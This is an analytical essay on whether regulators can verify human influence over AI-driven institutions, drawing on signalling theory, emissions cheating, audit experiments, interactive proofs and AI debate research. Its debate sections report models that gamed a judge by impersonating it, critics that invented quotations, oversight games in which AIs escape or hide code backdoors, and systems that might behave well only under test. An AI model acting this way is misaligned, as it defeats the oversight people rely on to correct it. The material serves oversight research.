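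The investigation also covered models that Anthropic had not released. In the documentation for a recent model, Anthropic had estimated a speedup of 1.7 times. METR got 1.9 on Anthropic's index of test scores and attributed the difference to newer, unreleased models. Anyone who studied only public models would therefore have missed part of the acceleration. On Chatbot Arena, by contrast, unpublished results made some companies look better than they were.

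Anthropic had the right to redact the report and removed most of the evidence METR found most useful. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended this in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. That is a serious reason, since publishing the evidence might increase the danger METR was trying to measure, but the redactions still leave the public relying on METR's judgment.

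Anthropic also plans to place evaluators from several outside organizations inside the company, with access comparable to its employees', according to Ghaffary in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. With that much access, they could choose their own samples and look for evidence outside the official records. Whether anyone else could check the evaluators' conclusions would depend on what Anthropic allowed them to publish.

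## Can evidence be made too costly to fake?

Even evaluators who work inside a company mostly see records that the company and its AI systems produce. These records can still be convincing if they are costly signals, meaning that a dishonest company would have to spend more to produce them than an honest one. If costly signals worked as evidence of human influence, a regulator would not have to outsmart the companies she monitors, because faking the evidence would cost them more than it was worth.

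### The price of being believed

*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) applies this idea to education. Employers can't see how productive an applicant will be, but they can see a degree, which takes less effort for more productive people to earn. A degree can therefore help employers sort applicants even if the course teaches nothing useful.

Suppose a regulator wants to know which companies let their staff overrule AI systems, and any company gains 1 if the regulator believes that it does. Companies signal this by submitting a detailed account of past reviews. An account of size s costs an honest company s/2, because its staff only have to describe reviews they did. It costs a dishonest company s, because someone has to invent the reviews and keep them consistent.

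If the regulator believes any company that sends an account of size 1.2, an honest company pays 0.6 and gains 0.4 overall. A dishonest company would pay 1.2 to be believed, which is worth only 1, so it doesn't send one. Any required size between 1 and 2 separates the two. Below 1, the dishonest company also sends an account, and above 2, neither does.

If AI makes accounts ten times cheaper for both companies, the requirement has to be between 10 and 20. At 12, the honest company still pays 0.6 and the dishonest one would still have to pay 1.2. The accounts are ten times longer, but the regulator learns no more than before. If AI instead makes the costs equal, no requirement works, because any account worth sending for one company is also worth sending for the other.

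If each unit costs an honest company h and a dishonest one d, the smallest account that separates them costs the honest company h/d, which depends only on the ratio of the two costs. If AI lowers h from 0.5 to 0.4 and d from 1 to 0.5, each unit becomes cheaper for both companies, but the minimum the honest company must spend to be believed rises from 0.5 to 0.8.

Cetemen and Ozdenoren (2026), in *AI and the Market for Signals*, find the same pressure in a model of workers who can buy AI output and submit it as their own. When less able workers buy it, the most able have to meet a higher standard, so they work harder than they did before AI unless AI output is very cheap. If the output is useful only as a signal, as exam answers are, no worker gains from access to AI as long as employers can still tell workers apart.

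A regulator also can't always raise the requirement. If she can read accounts only up to size 5, she can't offset the tenfold fall in costs, because the longest account she can ask for costs an honest company 0.25 and a dishonest one 0.5. Many indicators have a similar natural limit; for example, no company can report that people review more than 100 percent of its decisions.

### Peacocks and waste

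Biologists have their own version of the theory. In 1975 Amotz Zahavi proposed that a peacock's train is a believable sign of quality because it is a handicap that makes survival harder. He later extended this to all animal signals, arguing that a signal must handicap the signaller to be reliable. In 1990 Alan Grafen published a model in which signals are honest when each addition to the signal harms a low-quality male more than a high-quality one. Grafen concluded that any trait that signals quality "must be a handicap" (quoted in *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling*), and many biologists took his model as proof that Zahavi was right.

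Penn and Számadó (2019), in *The Handicap Principle*, argue that Grafen's model supports a different idea from Zahavi's, which was that waste itself keeps signals honest. In Grafen's model, differences in cost keep signals honest, and each male invests only as much as is worthwhile in his condition. Penn and Számadó add that, according to later theoretical work, the costs honest signalers actually incur are neither necessary nor sufficient for honesty.

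The example of the two companies shows why. An account that costs either company 0.9 is expensive but reveals nothing. If it costs an honest company nothing and a dishonest one 2, only the honest company sends it, so it separates the two perfectly at no cost to the sender. Signals can even separate companies with equal costs if honest ones gain more from being believed. Suppose belief is worth 2 to a company that plans to keep its human reviewers for decades and 1 to a company that will soon dismiss them. Only the first would then gain from sending a signal that costs either of them 1.5.

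A regulator who demanded 500 pages of documentation from every company would be making Zahavi's mistake. The paperwork would burden honest companies, and it would deter dishonest ones only if they found it harder to produce. A fine for false statements is closer to Grafen's model because honest companies never pay it, but someone has to discover which statements are false.

### Job applications after ChatGPT

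Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied written job proposals as a signal before and after AI made them easy to produce. On Freelancer.com, employers post small jobs and freelancers reply with a price and a short written proposal. The data cover about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications from January 2021 to July 2024. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and in April 2023 Freelancer.com gave freelancers with paid memberships a tool that writes a proposal with one click.

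Galdin and Silbert had an AI model score proposals on nine criteria, such as whether the freelancer had clearly read the details of the job. Tailoring to the job counted double, and proposals copied from the freelancer's own earlier ones got no credit for tailoring. The marketplace's click records showed how long most freelancers had spent on each application, which averaged about a minute and a half before ChatGPT.

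In that period, freelancers who spent longer on a proposal usually wrote a better-tailored one, and they were also more likely to complete the job with a five-star rating if hired. Employers seem to have understood this. On jobs with budgets between $30 and $250, a proposal that was one standard deviation better tailored raised a freelancer's chances of being hired as much as a price cut of $25.67.

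By 2024 the same advantage was worth only $14.85. Proposals from the marketplace's writing tool scored more than twice the old average, and those that took the least time tended to score highest. Well-tailored proposals no longer predicted good work. The time a freelancer spent on a proposal still did, almost as strongly as before, but employers couldn't see it.

To isolate the effect of losing the signal, Galdin and Silbert estimated a model of the market before ChatGPT and then simulated it without written proposals. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of freelancers 19 percent less often and the least able fifth 14 percent more often. The simulation removes more of the signal than had been lost by 2024, when employers still valued tailoring more than half as much as before. The results also depend on the assumption that able freelancers find it easier to write good proposals.

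Employers can look for other evidence, such as work histories. Cetemen and Ozdenoren cite a study by Cui and colleagues, which also used data from Freelancer.com. It found that employers gave more weight to work histories once AI writing tools arrived. A work history contains ratings from earlier employers, so an applicant can't just write a better one. But Galdin and Silbert estimate that reputation and other visible characteristics explain only about 3 percent of the variation in ability, so they are a poor replacement.

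A manager's written explanation of why she overruled an AI system resembles these proposals. A specific, well-argued explanation used to be evidence that someone had spent time on the case. Once a system can write one in seconds, the explanation is very weak evidence of that, even at companies where managers still think carefully.

### Evidence under supervision

Detecting AI-written text might make writing somewhat harder to fake again, but detection is unreliable. Cetemen and Ozdenoren cite an experiment at a British university in which examiners missed 94 percent of AI-written exam answers. Detection software can be set to miss fewer cases, but it then makes more false accusations. A watermark, a hidden pattern that identifies text as AI-made, may not help much, since researchers have proved that under fairly natural assumptions an attacker can remove any strong watermark without spoiling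 the text.

Some institutions now supervise people as they produce evidence. The Association of Chartered Certified Accountants, for example, moved its exams to test centers from March 2026 wherever centers were available. In *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling*, Vaccari (2026) uses the term "hard signal" for evidence that AI can't easily replace, such as a supervised work trial. Institutions have limited capacity to supervise, so Vaccari's model limits how much hard evidence each person can provide.

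Even a limited amount of supervised evidence can deter lying if the regulator also requires documents that are equally costly for every company. Suppose a company gains 1 from being believed, and each unit of supervised evidence costs an honest company 0.2 and a dishonest one 1. If the regulator has time to supervise only 0.6 units, faking them costs 0.6, so lying is still profitable. Adding documents that cost any company 0.45 raises the total to 1.05 for a dishonest company, which is more than it gains, and to 0.57 for an honest one. The documents alone would not distinguish honest companies from dishonest ones.

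In Vaccari's model, more supervision can leave employers knowing less about applicants. When the minimum of hard evidence rises, a company that sells AI assistance can change its product and prices to attract weaker applicants instead of stronger ones.

### A test that cars could recognize

Another weakness of supervision is that the measured party may behave well only while it is being supervised. Some carmakers exploited this with defeat devices, software that they used to pass emissions tests. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's page *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, Volkswagen and its subsidiaries sold about 590,000 diesel vehicles with such software in the United States from model year 2009 to 2016. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, which are harmful to health.

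Volkswagen's software detected emissions tests from the steering wheel's position, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure, according to the violation notice quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*. These readings closely matched the official test procedure. Testing more cars in the laboratory, or using better instruments, would have produced more clean results.

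Road tests produced the evidence that exposed the cars. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organization, hired a team at West Virginia University to test three diesel cars with portable instruments. ICCT's *In-use emissions testing of light-duty diesel vehicles in the U.S* describes tests on set routes in California and on a trip of nearly 4,000 kilometers between California and Washington State. Two of the cars were also tested in a laboratory at the California regulator. WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) reports that, on the road, one Volkswagen exceeded the US standard by a factor of 15 to 35 and another by a factor of 5 to 20.

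The researchers found a gap between two measurements without needing to know that the software existed. Regulators then pressed Volkswagen until it admitted the cause in September 2015. The project's funding was about $69,000, according to Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016), while Volkswagen's criminal penalty alone was $2.8 billion.

To pass on the road, Volkswagen would have had to run the emission controls whenever someone might be measuring, which is nearly the same as complying. A road test therefore comes close to the standard at which cheating takes as much effort as complying. A more capable car might still detect the instruments it was carrying, but sensors beside the road would be harder to detect.

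The discovery still came about five years after the first affected models, and it depended on someone deciding to look. ICCT later analyzed tests of European diesel cars from before 2017, when on-road testing began there. It found "suspicious" emissions in at least 77 percent of tests and vehicle averages, and it interprets this as a sign that manufacturers probably used illegal software. ICCT set the threshold itself, and high emissions don't prove what a car's software does, but Volkswagen was probably not the only manufacturer using such software.

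Testing three cars was enough to raise the alarm because every car of the same model ran the same software. A company can handle each decision differently, so checking three decisions would reveal much less about its managers' influence.

### Auditors in Gujarat

Outside measurers may have their own reasons to misreport. In Gujarat, India, plants that could cause heavy pollution must submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant normally chooses and pays its own auditor, so an auditor who reports bad news may lose a customer. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state regulator to test a different system at 473 plants over two years (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

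Under the usual system, auditors reported that only 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine solids in smoke. Independent technicians who measured the same chimneys found that 59 percent did. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75 and 100 percent of the limit, compared with 19 percent of the technicians'. This clustering just below the limit resembles the spike at eight minutes in English ambulance records. Many auditors had probably skipped some of the required measurements, because plants paid them about 24,000 rupees on average and a proper audit could cost around 40,000.

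For a random half of the plants, Duflo and colleagues changed several things at once:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, so the plant had no control over the payment.
- Technicians from engineering colleges that never audited these plants re-checked 20 percent of the readings without warning, typically about ten days after the audit.
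- In the second year the fee depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

False reports of compliance fell by about 80 percent. The plants also reduced their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. The dirtiest plants, which risked the harshest penalties, made the largest cuts. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported higher pollution under the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from better auditors.

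The new system raised the cost of lying but not of honest reporting. If an auditor can gain 10,000 rupees from a false report and technicians re-check one report in five, a penalty of more than 50,000 rupees makes lying lose money on average. Because the technicians measured the pollution themselves, skill at forging reports wouldn't have helped an auditor avoid getting caught.

Duflo and colleagues tested the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed, though they found non-experimental evidence that linking pay to accuracy helped. Some false reporting continued. Under the new system, 39 percent of the particulate readings were still just below the limit, compared with 14 percent in the re-checks. The results also come from a state where the regulator already punished violations. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off water or electricity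 at about a tenth of the plants.

An AI company that picks its own outside evaluators has the same influence over them as the plants had over their auditors. Assigning evaluators at random and paying them centrally would reduce that influence. Re-checks would be harder to apply to AI companies, because a chimney's smoke can still be measured ten days after an audit, while a manager's decision may leave only a record.

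### What intelligence makes cheaper

A capable AI system can write almost any text an evaluator might ask for. It can produce a year of consistent meeting minutes, or a plausible explanation for a decision it made for other reasons. Text, records and explanations therefore become less informative as the measured party becomes more capable. Greater intelligence is less helpful for faking three other kinds of evidence.

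- Physical effects. A plant that wants a cleaner chimney has to filter its smoke or burn less fuel, however clever its managers are. But a physical effect usually reaches the regulator through a sensor and a computer, which can be much easier to tamper with than the effect itself.
- Independent channels. To support a false payroll, a company would need the tax office, its bank and its employees to tell the same story. If each source has a 10 percent chance of going along with it and the three are independent, the company succeeds one time in a thousand. If all three copy their figures from the company's own files, it may succeed one time in ten. The interest rates that German banks charged were a partly independent check of this kind on the risk they reported.
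- Past commitments. Suppose a company has to deposit its AI system's recommendations with an outsider before anyone acts on them. A more capable system next year can't change what the company deposited this year. The deposit proves only that the recommendations existed at the time, so a company that planned far enough ahead could still have deposited false ones.

Mathematical checks can make some of this evidence more reliable, for example by showing that nobody has altered a deposited file, but they can't show that the file was accurate when the company deposited it.

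### The traces of a veto

Human influence sometimes leaves these kinds of evidence, which are harder to fake. Suppose a hospital's AI system recommends closing a ward, a manager refuses, and the ward stays open. An outsider holds a record of the system's recommendation, and patients, nurses and the electricity company can tell whether the ward is still running. Together, these facts show that a person used a veto and the hospital obeyed it.

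Counting vetoes would be a mistake. A company could raise the count by instructing its system to recommend things nobody wanted, so that managers could reject them, or by using a worse AI system. A company with excellent AI advice and attentive managers might record very few vetoes.

Expensive vetoes are more convincing, but expense alone doesn't prove that the hospital's managers have real influence. If closing the ward would save 2 million a year, keeping it open costs the hospital that much whether the managers have real influence or are acting out a script. Who chooses the vetoes matters more. If people the hospital doesn't control choose which recommendations to reject, and the hospital obeys every time, those people have influence whatever the hospital's motive, because the hospital could only fake obedience by rejecting the recommendations they chose.

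A regulator could therefore take a random sample of past vetoes and use outside evidence to check whether each decision held. If all 20 sampled vetoes held, she could be 95 percent confident that the hospital obeys at least 86 percent of all vetoes. Because she draws the sample afterward, the hospital can't know which vetoes to obey for show. She would also have to return later, in case the hospital quietly closed the ward six months after the check.

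A veto matters only if the outcome would otherwise have been different, so the regulator should compare recommendations that managers rejected with similar ones they didn't. If wards close in 90 percent of cases when nobody objects and 10 percent when a manager does, objecting seems to make a large difference. If they close half the time in both cases, the veto seems to have no effect. The comparison could still mislead if managers object mainly to closures that were unlikely to happen anyway. Asking managers to review a random selection of recommendations would reduce that problem.

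Other human decisions leave similar traces. A strike can stop production, a court order can force an agency to pay a claimant, and a vote can move money from one budget to another. An order to switch off an AI system should reduce the electricity its data center uses. In each case, someone outside the institution can date the decision and observe what followed.

All of this evidence concerns decisions that people tried to make. A company that wanted to avoid costly vetoes could have its AI system persuade managers that every recommendation was right, or show them only options the company would be happy to carry out. The managers would then have nothing to veto, and every veto in the regulator's sample could still have held. Inspectors who talk to the managers might notice this, but electricity meters and payment records would not show it.

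## Can a weaker party check a stronger one?

Some evidence discourages lying because it takes a lot of resources to fake. A checker can also catch a liar by asking a question that no amount of intelligence would help the liar answer. Computer scientists have proved that such tests exist even when the liar has unlimited computing power and the checker has an ordinary computer. This proof is the strongest formal argument against the claim that measurement must fail once the measured party is more capable than the checker.

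### Which graph was it?

A graph is a set of points with lines joining some of them, such as a chart of who knows whom in a company. Two graphs count as the same if relabeling the points of one turns it into the other. Six people who each know two others might form one ring of six or two separate triangles, and no relabeling turns one into the other. With thousands of points, it can be very hard to tell whether two graphs are the same.

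Suppose a powerful prover claims that two large graphs are different, and the checker can't tell. She can test the claim in three steps:

1. She secretly tosses a coin to pick one of the two graphs.
2. She relabels its points at random and shows the prover the result.
3. The prover has to say which graph she picked.

If the graphs are different, the prover can always work out which one was relabeled. If they are the same, the relabeled graph is equally likely to have come from either, so even a prover with unlimited computing power can only guess the coin flip. The chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is 1 in 1,048,576.

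*Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity* (Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson, 1991) presented a test for this problem as an example of an interactive proof. With very high probability, an interactive proof must convince the checker when a claim is true and expose a false claim whatever the prover does. The second condition covers even strategies that nobody has thought of yet. Surviving every known attack could not give the defenses in machine learning that guarantee.

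Goldreich and colleagues point out that a checker who never tosses coins can verify no more than she could by reading a written proof. In the graph test she also has to keep the coin secret, since a prover who saw it would pass every time. But Goldwasser and Sipser proved that whatever a checker can verify with secret coins, she can also verify by a different procedure in which the prover sees each toss but can't predict the next one when it answers.

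*IP = PSPACE* (Shamir, 1992) shows that a checker with a reasonable amount of time can use an interactive proof to verify exactly the claims that a computer could settle with a reasonable amount of memory, however long the computer took. These include claims about who would win certain complicated board games under perfect play, which the checker could never work out alone. Adi Shamir proved this at the end of 1989. In 1987, according to the timeline in *Lecture Notes 22*, it had looked as if interactive proofs might add little to written ones.

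### Rules that make honesty the best strategy

Economists have designed rules under which a cleverer player has nothing to gain by lying. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Suppose a painting is worth 100 to a bidder. If the highest rival bid is 80, she gains 20 whether she bids 90, 100 or 200. If the highest rival bid is 120, she can win only by paying 20 more than the painting is worth to her. Bidding 100 is therefore best whatever the others do, so predicting their bids wouldn't help her.

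A proper scoring rule does the same for forecasts. The Brier score, for example, penalizes a forecaster by the square of the difference between the probability she reports and the outcome, which is 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it doesn't. If she believes the chance of rain is 70 percent, her expected penalty is 0.21 if she reports 70 percent, 0.25 if she reports 90 and 0.30 if she reports 100. A more capable forecaster can lower her penalty only by forecasting better.

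These rules depend on assumptions that monitoring of human influence could easily break:

- Someone eventually observes the outcome. A bank's borrowers either default or don't, but no date arrives on which everyone learns how much influence people had.
- Players don't collude. If the painting is worth 80 to the only rival, the two bidders can agree that he will bid 10, which saves the winner 70 at the seller's expense.
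- Nobody can alter the outcome. Suppose a regulator scores a company's forecasts of whether managers will overrule its AI system. If they overrule it unpredictably half the time, the best forecast is 50 percent and the average penalty is 0.25. If the company stops them from overruling it at all, it can forecast zero and pay nothing, so the rule rewards it for removing the influence that the regulator wanted to measure.

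The forecaster must also have no other stake in her report. If the weather forecaster receives a bonus of 0.2 times the probability she reports, her best report rises from 70 to 80 percent. German banks had such a stake because reporting low default probabilities saved them capital. A scoring rule would have had to outweigh that saving.

### Two debaters and a judge

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a way to apply these ideas to questions that people have to judge. Two equally capable AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a less capable judge picks the winner. The hope is that refuting a lie is easier than defending one, which would make honesty the winning strategy.

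In theory, the judge may need to look at very little. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, analyze a form of cross-examination in which one debater writes out every step of a long calculation and the other points to a step that it says is wrong. The judge checks only that step. For a calculation with *s* elementary steps, she has to read at most

log₂(*s*) + 3

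bits of the transcript and the input. The logarithm is the cost of reading which step the second debater disputes, and the other three bits are the result of that step and its two inputs. A calculation with about a million steps requires 23 bits, and one with about a billion requires only 33.

Debate between all-powerful systems can settle the same broad class of problems as Shamir's interactive proofs. Barrington and Maciel (2000) write in *Lecture 14* that the surprising part of Shamir's theorem is that a checker who tosses coins can replace a clever opponent. In debate, the opponent is a second AI system.

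But the proofs assume everyone knows exactly which question the debate is about and that each step is either right or wrong. An argument about whether managers influenced a hospital's decision contains steps such as "the manager understood the alternatives", which a judge can't check by reading three bits.

### Experiments with human judges

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, asked 68 people, half with mainstream views and half skeptical, to judge claims about COVID-19. In some sessions two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o argued opposite sides, and in others a single copy argued for a randomly assigned side. Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 63.2 to 70.1 percent, while accuracy with a single copy fell from 61.4 to 60.0 percent. Judges who started with the right answer ended up wrong half the time when the single copy argued for the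 wrong one.

Debate also gave judges a better sense of how reliable their answers were. Their Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.231 after a debate, compared with 0.335 for judges with one adviser. Always reporting 50 percent would score 0.25, so the judges' stated confidence after a debate was only slightly more useful than no opinion.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used a more capable debater, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and obscure scientific and technological topics. They recruited judges so that about half began with a false belief about the topic. Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 percent, while a single adviser again produced no improvement. The judges chose between two statements, so guessing would have given 50 percent. With about a hundred judges per condition, 57.6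 percent is not clearly better than guessing.

When Carro and colleagues combined the judges' separate answers and weighted them by confidence, accuracy reached 65.3 percent. Individual judgments were right 61.3 percent of the time overall, and 74 percent of the time when the judge's stated confidence was at least 75 out of 100. A regulator could act only on confident verdicts, but would then have to leave many cases undecided.

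The single adviser is a weak baseline for debate in both studies because the researchers made it argue for the wrong answer half the time. If an AI system is right 90 percent of the time, a judge who always accepts its answer will also be right 90 percent of the time, and debate has to beat that. *Confirmation bias* (2025) emphasizes how hard it is to meaningfully help people who can already see the output of a system that is usually, but not always, correct.

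### Experiments with weaker AI judges

AI judges are cheaper than people, and researchers can test them on problems with known answers. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one AI system solved programming or logic puzzles, another criticized each solution and a weaker one decided whether it was correct. The critic helped in three of five model pairings, mainly by making judges less likely to accept wrong solutions. Most of the gain came from a single critique, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable.

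In the two pairings without a gain, the critic was no better than the judge at recognizing correct solutions. The judges also checked the solutions much less often once they had a critic's opinion. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, but they suggest that before relying on an AI critic, a regulator should test whether it is better than her staff at recognizing correct answers and whether her staff still check its claims.

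In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when AI systems train against a judge for a long time. They trained one of Google's Gemini models on math problems, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. Without a critic, the trained model learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge, and it did this in about 90 percent of its answers by 30 percent of the way through training. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell.

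Adding a critic that received a higher reward when the judge rejected the answer kept the judge reliable for much longer. The model's accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent, compared with 72.6 percent without the critic and 77.3 percent for a model trained with the correct answers. The gain at the peak is small, but accuracy also stayed near its peak, which matters more because developers without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop training.

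But the critic tried to fool the judge too. With no word limit, it won almost every time by exploiting the judge's preference for long critiques, so Kenton and colleagues imposed one. It also invented quotations when they deliberately weakened the judge. They think debate training will probably lead to fooling the judge unless developers restrict the players. They could tell which restrictions worked because math problems have answers to check against, and they warn that results may differ for questions involving value judgments.

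### How success falls as the gap grows

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how the chance of successful oversight depends on the capability gap. They had AI models of different abilities play four games in which one side tries to escape or mislead the other. Each model received separate ratings for its skill as an overseer and as an opponent. The ratings work as in chess, so the overseer's chance of winning is

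1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − overseer's rating) / 400))

If the opponent's rating for a particular game is 400 points higher, the overseer wins one time in eleven. A 400-point gap in general ability can produce a larger or smaller gap in that game. Engels and colleagues measured general ability by models' Chatbot Arena scores and estimated how often the overseer would win with a 400-point gap in those scores.

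| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Help a group to identify a hidden enemy | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice a hidden flaw in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI system from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% |

Debate looks much better than the other games, but a judge who tosses a coin is right half the time, so 51.7 percent is barely better than chance. The estimates also account for bridging the gap in several steps where that helps, with each trusted system overseeing a slightly more capable one. Every step has to work, so if each of three steps has a 90 percent chance of success, all three succeed only 73 percent of the time.

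These percentages are weak evidence of how likely real monitoring is to work. The researchers instructed models to act as adversaries in simplified games, and Chatbot Arena scores are an imperfect measure of ability that companies have been able to inflate. Comparing the games is more informative. In debate, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters gained almost nothing. In Backdoor Code, opponents gained more from greater ability than overseers did, but they gained by writing more programs that worked, not by hiding the flaws better.

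Some games limit what capability can achieve. Engels and colleagues also used one in which two players take turns adding between one and four to a count, and whoever reaches 21 wins. A player who starts with 1 and then always brings the count to 6, 11, 16 and 21 will beat any opponent, however intelligent. In the graph test, a liar can do no better than a coin toss. So a regulator may gain more by changing the game than by matching the other side's ability.

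### Claims exact enough to test

An interactive proof can't test the claim that people still have influence over this hospital. Whether two graphs are the same has a definite answer, but people who agreed on every fact about the hospital could still disagree about how much influence its managers have. A capable company could exploit that disagreement without saying anything false.

Some narrower claims are exact enough to check. For example, a company might claim that at most 5 percent of the entries in its register of vetoes are false. The regulator can test this by investigating 100 random entries, provided that the company deposits the register first and she can recognize a false entry when she investigates one. If more than 5 percent are false, she has less than a 0.6 percent chance of finding no false entries.

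A regulator could also adapt the graph test to check whether a manager's instructions change what a hospital does. Suppose that each week for 20 weeks, she tosses a coin to choose between two equally good suppliers and privately tells the manager which one to order from. The suppliers' own records show who received each order. If the manager's instructions have no effect, the chance that all 20 orders match the coin is less than one in a million. The hospital's AI system could fake this only if it learned the results of the tosses some other way, for instance by reading the regulator's messages.

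Passing this test would show that the hospital obeyed the manager about supplies, but not that it would obey her about closing a ward. A system that recognized the test could also obey only while the test lasted. The regulator can't extend the test to important decisions, because nobody should decide whether to close a ward by tossing a coin, so the method works best for decisions where influence matters least.

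Mathematics could ease the conflict between verification and commercial secrecy. Goldreich and colleagues proved that, if secure encryption exists, anyone who has a short written proof of a mathematical claim can convince a checker without revealing anything except that the claim is true. In principle, a company could deposit encrypted records and prove that they contain a human approval for every large payment, while keeping the payments secret. The proof wouldn't show that the records were true, which is also a limit of any other deposited file.

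### When the measurers use AI too

A regulator might try to close the capability gap with AI systems as capable as those of the companies she monitors. Such a system could read a million records and flag the 20 most suspicious, which her staff could then check against evidence from outside the company. This is similar to the cross-examination that Brown-Cohen and colleagues analyze. A false alarm wastes her staff's time but need not mislead them. Suspicious records that the system misses are a greater danger, because her staff will probably never look at them.

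An AI that checks a company's AI system may miss exactly what that system misses or hides, especially if one developer built both. Carro and colleagues found that enlarging a panel from three AI judges to seven didn't significantly improve its accuracy. Using different models as judges mattered more. Panels of seven read a debate and then discussed it. Discussion lowered the accuracy of panels made up of copies of one model from 50.9 to 48.1 percent, which could be chance, but raised that of mixed panels from 58.3 to 64.3 percent.

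In the panels of identical models, judges in a correct minority gave up their answer 16.5 percent of the time, while judges in a wrong minority corrected theirs only 8.6 percent of the time. In the mixed panels, the figures were 11.1 and 27.8 percent. The researchers had instructed the judges to hold true or false beliefs and had given the mixed panels different personas as well as different models, so model diversity could have a smaller effect in ordinary use.

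Checking can work even when the checker and the system it checks have a common origin. Kenton and colleagues used the same model as solver and critic, and the critic still helped because its reward rose when the solver's fell. A regulator could similarly reward a system for every error it reports that her staff confirm. But Engels and colleagues caution that advanced debaters might cooperate to deceive the judge, which would break the assumption that they compete, as collusion between bidders does in an auction.

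Few developers can build the most capable systems, so the regulator may have to buy her tools from a company she monitors. Anthropic's automation index has a similar problem, because the company's own models supplied the ratings. She could use systems from several developers and test them on cases her staff have already investigated, but that wouldn't reveal errors that her staff and all the systems make.

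People might also lose influence in her own office. If her staff accept findings that they can't check, AI systems will in effect decide which companies have enough human influence. To find out how far this has gone, she could have her staff decide a random sample of cases before they see the AI system's findings, and record how often they change their decisions after seeing them. Some of these cases would then need a full investigation, because a changed decision could be a correction or a mistake.

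## Can inspectors and professionals catch what indicators miss?

An inspector who visits a benefits office can pick a claim the office rejected last March and ask the caseworker who signed the decision to explain it. If the caseworker doesn't remember it, the inspector can open another file or phone the claimant. The office can't prepare for her questions as it would for a count of human signatures, because she may not know her next question until she hears the previous answer. She may also notice something that no form records, such as a caseworker who doesn't know how to override the computer.

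The case for professional judgment is that it gives an optimizer no fixed formula to work on. Judgment might also restore some of what Strathern thought audit leaves out. The blog post *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* applies a similar idea to human influence. Figures on AI use can't show whether programmers who let AI write all their code have lost anything important, so the post suggests adding interviews and other social-science studies of people who use AI in a given job.

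The post also proposes testing whether human overseers rubber-stamp AI decisions by sending them examples they ought to flag. If a tester slips 20 faulty recommendations into a manager's queue, a careful manager might stop 17, while one who rubber-stamps might stop two. One commenter objects that such tests concentrate on expected failures and miss institutional problems, such as staff who spot an error but say nothing for fear of liability.

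Optimizers can game judgment to some extent. An inspector who always starts with the newest files is following a formula, even if she has never written it down. A company with records of several hundred inspections could train a reward model to predict what inspectors will approve. Inspectors are harder to game if they do things the company can't predict, or ask people it doesn't control.

### Choosing which plants to inspect

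Regulators worry that inspectors who choose their own targets will spare their friends. In Gujarat, the researchers who reformed the state's environmental audits also tested what happens when inspectors lose some of that choice. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, a summary from J-PAL, a research network that runs such experiments, describes the test, which covered 960 highly polluting plants. For 481 of them, the researchers paid for enough extra inspections to reach the legal minimum, and a lottery decided which plants received the extra visits and when. Each of these plants was sure to get one visit in the first quarter of the year and had a 66 percent chance of another in each later quarter, or about three a year. The regulator still chose which of the other 479 to inspect.

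*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment that roughly doubled the number of inspections at a group of plants by adding random visits. Compliance rose only slightly. The random visits found fewer extreme violators than the visits the regulator chose itself. When it used its own judgment, the regulator visited half of the plants less than once a year, while the plants it expected to be dirtiest might receive ten visits. Duflo and colleagues used the experiment to estimate a model of the regulator's behavior. In their simulations, inspections the regulator assigned reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

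They also found that the regulator had poor information about which plants were polluting. Both findings can be true, because rough hunches are enough when a few plants do most of the harm. Suppose 10 plants in 100 are very dirty, and an inspection cuts pollution by 10 tonnes at a very dirty plant and by 1 tonne at any other. A random inspection cuts 1.9 tonnes on average. If an inspector's hunches lead her to a very dirty plant half the time, her inspections cut 5.5 tonnes on average, almost three times as much.

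The threefold advantage comes from a model rather than a direct comparison, and it concerns how inspectors choose which plants to visit. Gujarat has numerical pollution limits, so the inspectors didn't have to judge by intuition whether a plant was breaking them. An inspector of human influence would have to judge both where to look and whether what they found was a violation, and the experiment supports relying on inspectors' judgment only for deciding where to look.

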